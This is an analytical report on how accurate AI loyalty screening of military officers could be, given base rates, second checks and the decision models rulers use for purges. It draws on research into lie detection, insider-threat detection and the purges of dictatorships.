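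The table assumes that the test detects unspoken reluctance as well as it detects an active plot, which is unlikely. But a much worse test would still do fairly well at a high base rate. If it caught only 60 per cent of the disloyal and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the loyal, then at a base rate of 30 per cent, 56 per cent of those flagged would be disloyal, compared with 3 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent.

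The ruler then has a different problem because the test flags too many people. At a base rate of 30 per cent, it flags 3,050 of the 10,000 officers, and removing them all would still leave 300 who would defect in a crisis.

Most of those 3,050 would also never have defected, because the crisis might not come. Suppose that 30 per cent of officers would refuse to fire on a crowd, and that there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the ruler gives the order. Refusals then average 1.5 per cent a year, the same as the Turkish military's figure for the coup. But in 19 years out of 20 nobody refuses, so a ruler who looked only at those years would think the army almost perfectly loyal. In the other year 3,000 officers refuse at once, whereas spies mostly act one at a time.

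### Why the true rate is hidden

The National Research Council wrote that base rates "are never known" in any kind of screening. Even for spying, where investigators look hardest, the number of known cases from a given period keeps rising long after the period ends. Herbig's database gained 36 people after its 2008 edition, and some of them had started spying well before 2008.

Coup plots are harder still to count. A plot that its members abandon may leave no trace, and plotters who succeed take over the government and its records. Soldiers can also disguise a refusal to obey orders. In 1989 a Chinese divisional commander reportedly kept his troops out of central Beijing by pretending his radio had broken.

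Asking people directly is unreliable when an honest answer could end a career. A list experiment partly solves this problem. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages shows what share agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. When Grewal and colleagues used this method to ask about removing Algeria's army chief, they found 28 per cent support, close to the 24 per cent who supported his removal when asked directly.

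A ruler could in principle estimate how much disloyalty there is in the army with a list experiment, in which officers report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The experiment would not identify which officers were disloyal, and officers who suspected a trap might lie about the number.

Any estimate can also go out of date quickly. A survey of Ukrainian troops in Crimea in January 2014 would have measured loyalty to a government that fell in February, and Russia annexed Crimea in March.

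### Can a test detect a choice nobody has made?

Researchers and security professionals disagree about how far people who later turn disloyal were already inclined that way. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry group, assumes that a loyal employee "does not suddenly transform into a malicious insider", according to ClearanceJobs (2017). If the change is gradual, there is time for continuous monitoring to detect it.

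*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), an evidence review conducted for the Pentagon, found that certain personality traits and emotional problems are associated with a higher risk of insider attack. But only a small minority of people with those traits ever attack, and only after further stress. Much of the research starts with known attackers and looks backwards, so it is hard to tell how many people with the same traits never attacked. The risk also changes over a career. A scholar interviewed in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* describes background checks as "snapshots, not portraits".

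Both sides are mainly describing spies and saboteurs. Soldiers who face a crowd or an invading army may be more predictable as a group, because their choices depend partly on where they come from, which a personnel file would show. Grewal surveyed 72 retired senior Tunisian officers about the 2011 uprising and found that those from the country's neglected interior, where many of the protests began, were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters, according to a summary by ffm-online.

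Such clues can still be wrong about individuals. One member of the Crimean garrison who stayed loyal to Ukraine had been born in Magadan, in Russia's far east, and told The Moscow Times that "you only swear an oath once". A system that scored officers by birthplace would probably have flagged this one. How useful a clue is also depends on the crisis. A family home in Sevastopol made an officer more likely to stay behind when Russia took Crimea, but it would have been little help in predicting whether the same officer would shoot at protesters in Kiev, so a ruler who tests for latent disloyalty has to guess what the crisis will be.

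It therefore makes sense to call latent disloyalty detectable only when a test concerns a specific crisis and has some record of predicting what people did in similar ones. Few rulers have such a record. Screening also makes it harder to build one, because when a ruler dismisses a colonel who seems likely to refuse an order, nobody learns whether the colonel would have obeyed.

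## How accurate can AI screening be, and can a second check clear the wrongly flagged?

The army's test, with its 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, is hypothetical. Nobody appears to have published error rates for a real AI loyalty test. The closest evidence comes from three tasks that such a test would probably include: inferring people's politics from what they write, judging whether they are lying, and finding malicious insiders in computer logs.

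### Inferring political views from writing

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had two language models guess whether users of two online forums were Republicans or Democrats. For Reddit users, the better model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.83 from comments on politics and 0.80 from comments on other subjects. An F1 score combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of the group it finds, and random guessing would score 0.5 here. Comments about religion or economics revealed more about a user's party than comments about sport or music. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

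The Reddit test contained 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats, a base rate of about 50 per cent. If the model recognized both groups equally well, a score of 0.80 means its sensitivity and specificity were each about 80 per cent, and about four in five of the people it labelled Republican were Republicans. In the army of 10,000 officers, 100 of them disloyal, the same error rates would flag 80 disloyal officers and 1,980 loyal ones, so only 4 per cent of those flagged would be disloyal.

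The task was also easier because the researchers picked Reddit users whose comments consistently won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum, which left out people with mixed views or none. Officers under a suspicious ruler have a strong reason to disguise their politics, but few of these users had any.

### Detecting lies

Researchers have been trying to detect lies by computer for much longer, with worse results. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 models that judged written or transcribed statements. Their average accuracy, adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies, was 74.4 per cent. Large language models did slightly worse than older and simpler methods. Most of the language models were given only a prompt, without training on examples of lies, and the review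 missed the newest models because its search ended in March 2025.

The review also shows that balanced tests overstate how well these models perform. When either lies or truths made up 90 per cent of the statements, the average model got 83.6 per cent right, but a program that gave every statement the more common label would have got 90 per cent right. Accuracy fell by about 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. In some studies, a model trained to spot false opinions did no better than chance at spotting false intentions.

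Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements, of which 284 were lies, a base rate of 41 per cent. When given no extracts from the research literature, the models caught 43.8 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the truthful statements. At those rates, the army's security service would flag 44 disloyal officers and about 3,750 loyal ones, and a flagged officer would be only slightly more likely to be disloyal than one picked at random.

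The instructions affected how often the models accused people much more than how accurate the models were. When the prompt described a theory that people are honest by default, the models judged 88 per cent of statements truthful. When it described a theory based on verifiable details, they judged only 32 per cent truthful. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 per cent under all seven theories tested. Telling the software to be more suspicious therefore works much like lowering the cut-off for flagging someone, and mostly flags more people, both liars and truthful ones. In one set of interviews, in which students denied cheating, a prompt about leaked emotions led the models to call three-quarters of the truthful students liars.

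### Finding insiders in computer logs

The best figures come from computer security. In *DMFI* (2025), Kong, Liu and colleagues trained language models on records of logins, emails, web visits and file use, divided into sessions of one user's activity for one day. Their system caught 92.9 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of the normal ones. About 20 per cent of the sessions were malicious, and at that base rate 95 per cent of the flags were right.

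The table applies the error rates from all three tasks to a single screening of the army. It assumes that the political test and the average lie detector were equally accurate for both groups.

| Task | Base rate in the test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of flagged who are disloyal, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics from Reddit comments | 50% | about 80% | about 20% | 4% |
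| Lies, average of published models | 50% (adjusted) | about 74% | about 26% | 3% |
| Lies, four language models | 41% | 44% | 38% | 1% |
| Insiders, simulated logs | about 20% | 93% | 0.9% | 51% |

The insider result looks much better than the others, but its error rate is per day. A service that screened 10,000 officers daily would get about 90 false alarms a day. If the errors were independent, it would flag about 90 per cent of loyal officers at least once in 250 working days.

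The logs were also artificial, drawn from CERT, a widely used collection of simulated company records. According to *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026), one version has 70 malicious users among 1,000. Beadles and Cain explain that researchers rely on CERT because real records with reliable labels are hard to get, and they caution against treating results on synthetic data as a guide to real use.

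Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five security experts to rate the realism of CERT's records, and the average was 1.78 out of 5. Many of the emails in CERT are meaningless strings of words. When the researchers trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on newly simulated companies, three flagged everything, innocent or not.

Kong and colleagues' test also had an unrealistically high share of malicious sessions. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used synthetic logs in which only about 1 per cent of the entries were threats, to imitate real logs. At that base rate, as the table shows, only about half of the system's flags would be right, instead of 95 per cent.

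Real logs can also be much harder to search than simulated ones. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a system that found 61 per cent of attacks in a simulated company, with about six false alarms a day. Canale also tried several detection methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had staged intrusions. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the methods detected the intruders only once. One reason is that the simulation linked 35 kinds of log, while the Los Alamos data included only one.

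### Why accuracy in real use is unknown

A security service usually knows of too few defectors to measure a test's accuracy well. If a test flags nine of ten confirmed spies, its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. Future spies may also behave differently from past ones. Canale's system detected 88 per cent of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17 per cent of attacks of other types.

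The service can get more training examples by labelling as disloyal everyone it has ever accused. The model then learns to recognize the kind of person who gets accused, which in Turkey's case partly meant people on lists drawn up by their rivals. Suppose the service trains a new model on the results of its first screening, labelling the 585 flagged officers disloyal and the other 9,415 loyal. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would score 100 per cent in testing. But only 15 per cent of the officers it flagged would be disloyal, and its training examples of loyal officers would include ten disloyal ones.

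Doubtful labels are common even in academic research. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of the reports they reviewed used statements whose truth researchers could clearly verify. In about a quarter of the reports, researchers had inferred who was lying, sometimes from court verdicts or other people's impressions. The National Research Council found in 2003 that American agencies that screened staff with polygraphs did not collect data in a form that could show how accurate the tests were.

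People also change their behaviour once they know what a test looks for. An officer who knows the service reads messages can stop complaining in them. The National Research Council raised this concern about the polygraph, because people can deliberately alter every bodily response it measures, and serious spies have the strongest reason to learn how. Suppose half the disloyal officers the army's test would have caught learn to pass it. The test then flags 45 disloyal officers and the same 495 loyal ones, and its predictive value falls from 15 to 8 per cent. The service may not notice, because its accuracy figures date from before people adapted.

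### What a second check can do

Doctors deal with false positives by testing again. A woman with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, which is more accurate but too invasive to give to everyone. A security service could likewise save its more thorough checks for the 585 flagged officers.

Suppose the regime has a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, so that a loyal officer wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other loyal officer to be flagged by the second. Of the officers already flagged, the second test flags 81 of the 90 disloyal ones and about 25 of the 495 loyal ones, so the share of flagged officers who are disloyal rises from 15 to 77 per cent. A third such test would leave 73 disloyal officers and about one loyal officer flagged.

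Each check also clears some disloyal officers, so 19 of the original 100 are still in their posts after two checks, and 27 after three. A ruler who fears a coup may prefer to give both tests to everyone and dismiss anybody who fails either. That would remove 99 of the 100 disloyal officers, along with about 965 loyal ones. A second test therefore protects loyal officers only if the ruler uses it to clear people who failed the first.

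Real follow-up checks, such as careful interviews, are also weaker than the one in this example. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) puts the accuracy of people using the best interviewing and scoring methods at around 70 per cent, which it says is often considered too low for sensitive real-life settings. If an interview had a sensitivity and specificity of 70 per cent and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave 63 disloyal officers and about 150 loyal ones under suspicion, a predictive value of 30 per cent.

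The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that there was no more accurate test to give people who failed a polygraph, as there is in medicine with the biopsy. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several methods in sequence but found no serious research on doing so. No such follow-up test seems to have emerged since. Loconte and colleagues found that the accuracy of lie detection has stayed at about 70 to 75 per cent across very different methods.

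Computer security researchers have made more progress and now measure how well AI performs as a second check. When Canale had language models review alerts in the simulated company, the models dismissed 90 per cent of the false alarms, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. An equally accurate check of the army's flagged officers would leave about 50 loyal officers and between 50 and 62 disloyal ones under suspicion. Slightly more than half of these suspects would be disloyal, but the service would have cleared at least 28 disloyal officers it had already flagged.

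Canale reduced these losses by limiting what the model could dismiss. The riskiest alerts always went to human analysts, and the model could dismiss the others only when highly confident. With Gemini 4 as the reviewer, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in the first three simulations, and four of 23 in three new ones. In a loyalty service, the same design would stop the software from clearing the officers with the highest scores, so a loyal officer among them would have to convince a human.

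### When both tests make the same mistakes

The rise to 77 per cent depends on the two tests making independent errors. If the second test flags exactly the same people as the first, the predictive value stays at 15 per cent. The table shows some cases in between, assuming that the second test still flags 81 of the 90 disloyal officers.

| Share of wrongly flagged officers who also fail the second test | Loyal officers still flagged | Share of flagged who are disloyal |
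|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 77% |
| 20% | 99 | 45% |
| 50% | about 250 | 25% |
| 100% | 495 | 14% |

For at least half of the remaining suspects to be disloyal, the second test has to clear about 84 per cent of the officers the first one wrongly flagged.

Errors are most likely to be independent when the tests use different information. Two AI models reading the same messages will probably both misunderstand the same bitter joke, and copying an informer's lie into three databases adds no evidence for it. Bank records are a better check on a suspicion that began with messages, because an officer who makes bitter jokes is no more likely than anyone else to receive unexplained money. But two different sources can still mislead for the same reason, since an officer with a brother abroad may both write to a foreign address and receive money from one.

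A polygraph is a poor second check for a different reason. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react to the test as liars do if others believe they are guilty. A loyal officer who knows the software has flagged them might fail the polygraph for that reason. An examiner who has seen the software's score may also be inclined to read the charts as confirming it.

Human reviewers can trust a machine's judgment too little or too much. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people trusted an AI lie detector less the more certain it was that someone was lying, which made the results less accurate. Loconte and colleagues note that under other conditions people rely too much on an algorithm's advice. Secret police would probably tend to agree with the machine, because clearing an officer who later joins a plot could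 put the reviewer under suspicion too.

It is also easier to find independent evidence of spying and plotting, which leave traces, than of a refusal that has not happened yet. A second check on an officer who might refuse to fire on a crowd can only collect more hints about the officer's attitudes, so it is likely to make some of the same errors as the first.

### How cheap follow-up checks could become

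Canale's Gemini 4 reviews cost about $2 for roughly 160 alerts. At that price, a service could check all 585 flagged officers for about $7. An officer's file is much longer than a security alert, but even if each check cost a thousand times as much, the total would be about $7,000. A state that could afford to screen its officers could easily afford this.

The same software could look for innocent explanations, such as a relative's wedding that accounts for a foreign payment. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested something similar with ten language models in a simulated company. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then logged in under the employee's name. The better models recognized that the employee was a victim, while the weaker ones detected the attack but blamed the employee. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in the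 number of false alarms they raised at the first stage. The simulation had only three wrongdoers, so the best models' perfect final scores are weak evidence that they would do as well elsewhere.

AI makes it easy to reread evidence, but gathering new evidence can still take a lot of work. If a jealous colleague has falsely reported an officer, a hundred AI reviews of the file may all repeat the mistake. Somebody may have to interview the neighbours or find out where the officer was at the time. Where the state has already linked its bank, travel and phone records, software can do more of this work, but the service still has to ask it to look for reasons to clear people.

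### When the second check is an interrogation

Some regimes check suspicions by interrogating suspects until they confess. If 95 per cent of people confessed under torture, whether or not they were disloyal, about 86 disloyal and 470 loyal officers would confess among the army's 585 flagged officers. The service would then record that the AI had been right about 95 per cent of its suspects, when it had been right about only 15 per cent.

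These confessions carry no information about loyalty, because loyal and disloyal people are equally likely to make them. But if trained spies hold out longer than ordinary officers, a suspect who confesses is slightly less likely to be a spy than one who does not.

Milder pressure can also work without an accurate test. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph draws more confessions than a fake one that the suspect believes is real. An interrogator could likewise show the suspect an AI score as proof that the service already knows everything.

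A confession is independent evidence if it leads to something the interrogators did not know and can check, such as a hidden radio or a secret bank account. When the interrogators supply the story, as Soviet interrogators often did under Stalin, the confession only repeats the accusation. If it also names accomplices, they become suspects too and may be just as innocent.

A service that records these confessions as confirmed cases will train its next model on the last one's mistakes. The next model will flag similar people, most of whom will also confess, so the test will seem almost always right. A ruler who sees only those results will have little reason to order a better check.

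## When does it pay a ruler to remove people who are mostly innocent?

A ruler may know that only 90 of the 585 officers the army's test flagged are disloyal, but not which 90. Whether to dismiss all 585 then depends on how much keeping a disloyal officer would harm the ruler, compared with dismissing a loyal one.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that false positives and false negatives both seriously harm autocrats, who therefore face a "calibration dilemma". If the cut-off is low, the software flags many innocent people. This gives them and their families a new grievance and shows everyone else that obedience does not keep people safe. The security service can also miss real threats among so many alerts. If the cut-off is high, genuine opponents can organise unnoticed. In one of their examples, a model that is right 99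 per cent of the time screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags about 1,000 innocent people for each threat it catches.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI will not remove the dilemma, because serious opponents will still be rare and people will still change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for. Officials will also keep distorting the data, hiding trouble when superiors want calm and exaggerating it when they want vigilance. Regimes therefore swing between strict and loose settings. The main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a colour that could decide whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people got a red code by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned codes red to keep bank depositors away from a protest. Demonstrations against the restrictions spread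 across the country in November 2022, and the government lifted many of the controls in December.

This is weaker evidence about loyalty tests than it first appears, because the lockdowns also confined people whose codes were correct. The article's Iranian example points the other way. Street cameras failed to enforce the dress code for women or prevent the mass protests of January 2026, but the regime survived by shooting protesters, and a ruler prepared to do that can withstand a great deal of backlash.

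### Why officers differ from the public

Anastasopoulos and Lian write mainly about whole populations. They accept that AI is more reliable when the state already has a suspect than when it has to pick risky people out of millions. Screening an army falls between these two cases, because the officers are not suspects, but there are only thousands of them and the state has a file on each one.

Officers are also easier to replace than citizens, because a government can dismiss a colonel and promote a major. But officers have weapons and troops, so a purge that frightens the survivors could lead some of them to plot against the government.

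The problem of too many alerts mostly disappears if the ruler does not intend to investigate them. Finding the 90 disloyal officers among 585 suspects could take months, but the ruler can dismiss all 585 with one order.

The National Research Council found that polygraph screening had "extremely serious limitations" for an agency trying both to identify security risks and to protect valued employees. That verdict depends on the agency having both goals, and some rulers care only about identifying security risks.

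### The break-even ratio

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, offers a simple way to compare the two mistakes. Let *L* be the loss a ruler expects from leaving one disloyal officer in post, and *C* the cost of losing one loyal officer. Removing everyone flagged avoids a loss of *L* for each disloyal officer and costs *C* for each loyal one. It therefore pays when

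*L* / *C* > loyal people flagged / disloyal people flagged

The right-hand side is the false positive index. In the army it is 5.5, so the purge pays if a missed defector is more than 5.5 times as costly as a lost loyal officer. In the council's example of ten spies among 10,000 staff, with the cut-off set to catch eight of them, the ratio has to exceed 200. (If replacing a disloyal officer also costs *C*, the army's figure rises to 6.5.)

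For a ruler who fears a coup, *L* is a small share of the enormous loss from being overthrown. Suppose the army's 100 disloyal officers give a coup a 10 per cent chance of succeeding this year, and that this chance falls in proportion to their number. Removing 90 of them cuts the chance to 1 per cent, but the purge also removes 495 loyal officers. It is worthwhile if the ruler would rather lose 5,500 loyal officers than be overthrown. That is more than half the officer corps, but a ruler who expects to be shot after a coup might well accept it.

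If the initial chance of a successful coup were only 1 per cent, the figure would be 55,000 officers, more than five times as many as the army has. A ruler who feels secure therefore has much less reason to purge than one who fears a coup.

Breaking even only means that a purge is better than doing nothing. A ruler who can also choose the cut-off should lower it only as long as catching the extra defectors is worth losing the extra loyal people. The table applies this rule to the three cut-offs in the council's example.

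| Change in cut-off | Extra spies removed | Extra loyal staff removed | Loyal staff lost per extra spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no purge to high | 2 | 39 | about 20 |
| From high to middle | 3 | 301 | about 100 |
| From middle to low | 3 | 1,258 | about 420 |

If a ruler considers a missed spy 250 times as harmful as the loss of a loyal employee, the low cut-off is better than no purge, because it dismisses about 200 loyal people for each spy caught. The middle cut-off is better still, because the low one catches only three more spies and dismisses about 420 more loyal people for each of them. A low base rate therefore restrains this ruler, who dismisses 340 loyal people instead of 1,598. Among these three cut-offs, it prevents the purge altogether only if the ruler considers a missed spy less than about 20 times as harmful as the loss of a loyal employee.

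### When a test saves innocent people and when it condemns them

Without a test, the ruler could only remove officers at random. In the army, that would mean removing 99 loyal officers for each disloyal one, so it would benefit the ruler only if *L* were more than 99 times *C*. The test lets the ruler treat flagged and passed officers differently. Those who pass include about 940 loyal officers for each disloyal one.

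| How many times as costly a missed defector is as a lost loyal officer | Best choice without the test | Best choice with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5.5 | Remove nobody | Remove nobody |
| 5.5 to 99 | Remove nobody | Remove the 585 flagged |
| 99 to about 940 | Remove everyone | Remove the 585 flagged |
| More than about 940 | Remove everyone | Remove everyone |

In the second row, the test causes 495 loyal officers to lose their posts, while in the third it lets 9,405 keep posts they would otherwise have lost. The calculation assumes that losing any loyal officer does the ruler the same harm. That cannot hold for a whole army, because the ruler could not do without the last few hundred officers. The assumption is more realistic for a single unit that the ruler could disband, such as a palace guard.

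*Purging the Police in Nascent Democracies* (Nalepa and Piotrowska, 2024) models how new democracies deal with the security services they inherit, and finds a similar pattern. In the model, reformers are most likely to vet officers one by one when the officers are moderate in both competence and ideology. If most are incompetent or devoted to the old regime, reformers remove everyone, and if most are skilled and moderate, they keep everyone. Checking individuals is worthwhile only if the result might change the decision. The paper also compares the 49 regional commissions that vetted Poland's communist secret police. The Nowy Sącz commission barred almost 70 per cent of its officers without interviewing any, while Gdańsk's let more than 90 per cent stay.

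If a ruler added an equally accurate, independent second test, about 81 disloyal officers and 25 loyal ones would fail both. Removing them would benefit the ruler even if missing a defector did only a third as much harm as losing a loyal officer. Some rulers who would not purge on the first test alone would therefore purge officers who failed both.

Another nine disloyal officers and about 470 loyal ones would fail only the first test, or 52 loyal officers for each disloyal one. If *L* is less than 52 times *C*, the ruler should let the second test clear them. If *L* is more, the ruler should remove them anyway, along with the same numbers of disloyal and loyal officers who failed only the second test. Adding a second test therefore protects loyal officers from a moderately fearful ruler but leads a very fearful one to remove more people.

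### What the ruler gains

A ruler who removes all 585 flagged officers loses 5.9 per cent of the force but reduces the disloyal share of the force from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. Dismissing 585 officers at random would leave that share at 1 per cent.

Some of that gain disappears when the ruler fills the vacancies. If 1 per cent of the new officers are disloyal, they add about six disloyal officers, and the disloyal share of the full army rises to 0.16 per cent. If 15.4 per cent are disloyal, the same share as among those purged (the test's positive predictive value), the army is back to 1 per cent and the purge has not reduced disloyalty. A purge followed by replacement reduces disloyalty only if the newcomers are more loyal than the people they replace.

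This is easy to achieve in the army, but harder when disloyalty is very rare. With the low cut-off in the polygraph example, only about one in 200 people flagged is a spy. If a foreign service filled slightly more than one in 200 of the vacant posts with spies, the agency would end up with more spies than it started with.

Removing a loyal commander can also make a ruler safer from coups. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, purged officers lose their command, their power to reward subordinates and the meetings where they could coordinate with their peers. Other officers also avoid them because of the stigma. This makes it harder for purged officers to organise a challenge, whether or not they intended one. A ruler who worries more about which generals could lead a coup than about which ones want to may not regard dismissing a loyal but powerful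 general as a mistake.

But the most powerful commanders may be too dangerous to remove. Nalepa and Piotrowska summarise research by the political scientist Jun Sudduth, who found that dictators purge rivals when those rivals are temporarily weak, because a strong rival might respond with a coup. A purge may therefore suggest that the ruler feels strong. An article in the Journal of Democracy rejects as a misreading the usual explanation for why Xi Jinping began removing his own loyalists, which was that he was struggling to keep control.

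### How large a purge does a ruler need?

The break-even ratio is calculated as if each defector were a separate danger, but some threats depend on how many people defect. A revolt, for example, fails unless enough people join it. In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) built a model of this kind to explain Stalin's mass repression of ordinary citizens. They did not design it for purges of the party elite, so applying it to officers goes beyond its original purpose.

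In the model, a share *a* of the population are enemies who would join a revolt, and the ruler survives as long as that share is no higher than *t*. The secret police label each person as an enemy or not, with equal accuracy for enemies and non-enemies. The labels have a positive predictive value of *q*.

Suppose the ruler removes a share *m* of the population, all of them labelled as enemies. This removes *q* × *m* enemies and leaves *a* − *q* × *m* of them in a population of 1 − *m*. The ruler is just safe when the remaining enemies make up a share *t* of the remaining people:

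*a* − *q* × *m* = *t* × (1 − *m*)

Solving for *m* gives the size of purge the ruler needs:

*m* = (*a* − *t*) / (*q* − *t*)

If enemies make up 10 per cent of the population and the ruler can survive 5 per cent, the results are as follows.

| How often the labels are right | Share of labelled people who are enemies | Share of population the ruler must remove | Innocent people removed, as a share of population |
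|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 32% | 25% |
| 80% | 31% | 19% | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 11% | 6% |
| 99% | 92% | 6% | 0.5% |

When labels are right 70 per cent of the time, the ruler has to remove more than three times as many people as there are enemies, and about four-fifths of those removed are innocent. The ruler's wish to survive and poor information are enough to explain this, without any error or cruelty. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) conclude in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* that such a ruler will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies.

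With these values of *a* and *t*, a single purge can make the ruler safe only if the labels are right at least 68 per cent of the time. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, the police would label 42 per cent of the population as enemies. After removing all of them, enemies would still make up about 7 per cent of those left, too many for the ruler to be safe.

The number of people a ruler needs to remove depends as much on the ruler's security as on the quality of the police. If labels are right 90 per cent of the time, a ruler who could survive with 8 per cent of the population as enemies would need to remove about 5 per cent of the population, while one who could survive with only 2 per cent as enemies would need to remove 17 per cent.

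### Better information has two effects

The table shows that better information makes a purge smaller, but Gregory and colleagues prove that it also makes repression more attractive. In their model, the ruler weighs the losses from removing people against holding elections. More accurate labels mean fewer removals, which reduces those losses, while the value of holding elections stays the same.

A purge budget is the share of a group that a ruler can remove before the losses outweigh the gain in safety. Suppose it is 20 per cent in the example above. If labels are right 70 per cent of the time, the ruler would have to remove 32 per cent of the population, which exceeds the budget, so there is no purge. If accuracy rises to 80 per cent, the purge needed falls to 19 per cent, and the ruler goes ahead. The improvement in police accuracy therefore leads to a purge in which innocent people making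 up 13 per cent of the population lose their freedom or their lives.

Further improvement then helps the innocent. At 90 per cent accuracy the purge takes 6 per cent of the population who are innocent, and at 99 per cent it takes 0.5 per cent. Even that is worse for them than the 70 per cent test, which was too inaccurate for the ruler to use. AI screening would therefore reduce the number of innocent victims under a ruler who was already purging on weaker evidence, and increase it under one who had held back because the evidence was too weak.

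### Weaknesses in the argument

The model assumes that the ruler knows how many enemies there are, but in practice a ruler can only guess, because enemies hide. Suppose the ruler believes that 10 per cent of the population are enemies when the true figure is 1 per cent, and that the police label people correctly 90 per cent of the time. The ruler plans to remove 11 per cent of the population. The police label slightly fewer people than that as enemies, so the ruler removes everyone they label, and about 92 per cent of those removed are innocent. The purge was unnecessary, because the ruler could have survived even if 5 per cent of the population were enemies.

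Gregory and colleagues take the ruler's own beliefs about the threat as given. In their account, an enemy of the people "was whomever Stalin decided was an enemy". This lets them explain a purge without deciding whether the threat was real, but it makes the model hard to prove wrong, because a large enough imagined threat can make almost any purge look rational. The model is more useful for predicting how a ruler with given fears would respond to better information.

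The model also assumes a fixed number of enemies. As acknowledged in the paper, a purge might frighten some people out of becoming enemies and turn others into enemies. If it created enough new ones, the ruler would have to keep purging just to stop their number from growing.

Enemies in the model are also interchangeable, which may be reasonable for a mass revolt but not for a coup, where a few well-placed people matter most. Sonin and Alexei Zakharov later studied the purge of the Red Army, using records of 1,864 people who held the rank of general in 1936. Their model implies that a purge meant to break up a conspiracy should select people by their connections, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Will purges make America great again?* A service that did this would consider each officer's connections as well as their score. It might remove far fewer people, but a loyal officer with friends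 under suspicion would be in more danger.

Losing some officers also hurts a ruler more than losing others. Nalepa and Piotrowska describe research on Egypt after the 1952 coup, based on more than 600 biographical records. Gamal Abdel Nasser weighed the threat each officer posed against his competence, and kept some who had served the old order because he thought they were capable. But Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have argued that a more capable adviser is more likely to betray a ruler. If so, *L* and *C* tend to rise together, and talent protects a general less than it seems to.

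A ruler can also respond to suspicion by moving subordinates between posts instead of dismissing them. Baturo and Olar show that many autocrats, especially long-lasting ones, do this. When mass protests shook Belarus in 2020, Alexander Lukashenko transferred the officials who had failed to foresee them. Suppose that transferring a loyal officer does a tenth as much harm to the ruler as dismissing one, and that transferring a defector prevents half the harm he would do. In the army example, transferring all 585 flagged officers would be worthwhile once a missed defector did more than 1.1 times as much harm as the loss of a loyal officer. Dismissing them would be better only above 9.9 times, compared with the original break-even ratio of 5.5. Less harmful alternatives therefore lead rulers to act on weaker suspicions, but less harshly.

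Finally, both calculations cover a single decision, but one purge affects whether the ruler will want another. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat but gives the dictator more to fear from losing power later. He then puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when choosing subordinates, which makes a serious policy mistake more likely. Having more to fear from losing power also means a higher *L* in the break-even ratio. A first purge could therefore make a second one look worthwhile even if the test had not improved and fewer disloyal people remained.

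### Purges that make people work harder

So far this report has treated purges only as a way to get rid of disloyal people. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) adds a second purpose, to frighten those who remain into working harder. Its model covers the rank and file of a party or bureaucracy and applies little to elites. Officials count as loyal if they share the ruler's aims. The others may be opportunists or hidden opponents, so disloyalty here means a lack of commitment and need not lead to defection.

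Each official works on a separate task, and the ruler sees only whether it succeeds. Loyal officials care more about the result, so they work harder and succeed more often. Failure is therefore weak evidence of disloyalty, because loyal officials sometimes fail and disloyal ones often succeed. The ruler decides what share of unsuccessful officials to purge and how harshly to punish those purged, then fills their posts with newcomers.

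Harsher punishment always makes officials work harder, and at first it also improves the ruler's choice of whom to keep. As the threat grows, loyal officials increase their effort more than disloyal ones do, so a larger share of those who still fail are disloyal, and the ruler has more reason to purge them. Once the ruler is purging everyone who fails, harsher punishment no longer improves that choice. It raises everyone's effort by the same amount, so more disloyal officials succeed and go undetected.

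An invented example with 300 officials, 100 of them loyal, shows what happens at that stage. The ruler dismisses everyone who fails.

| | Milder punishment | Harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal officials who succeed | 40 | 80 |
| Disloyal officials who succeed | 20 | 100 |
| Officials dismissed | 240 | 120 |
| Loyal officials after replacement, if a third of newcomers are loyal | 120 | 120 |
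| Loyal officials after replacement, if half of newcomers are loyal | 160 | 140 |

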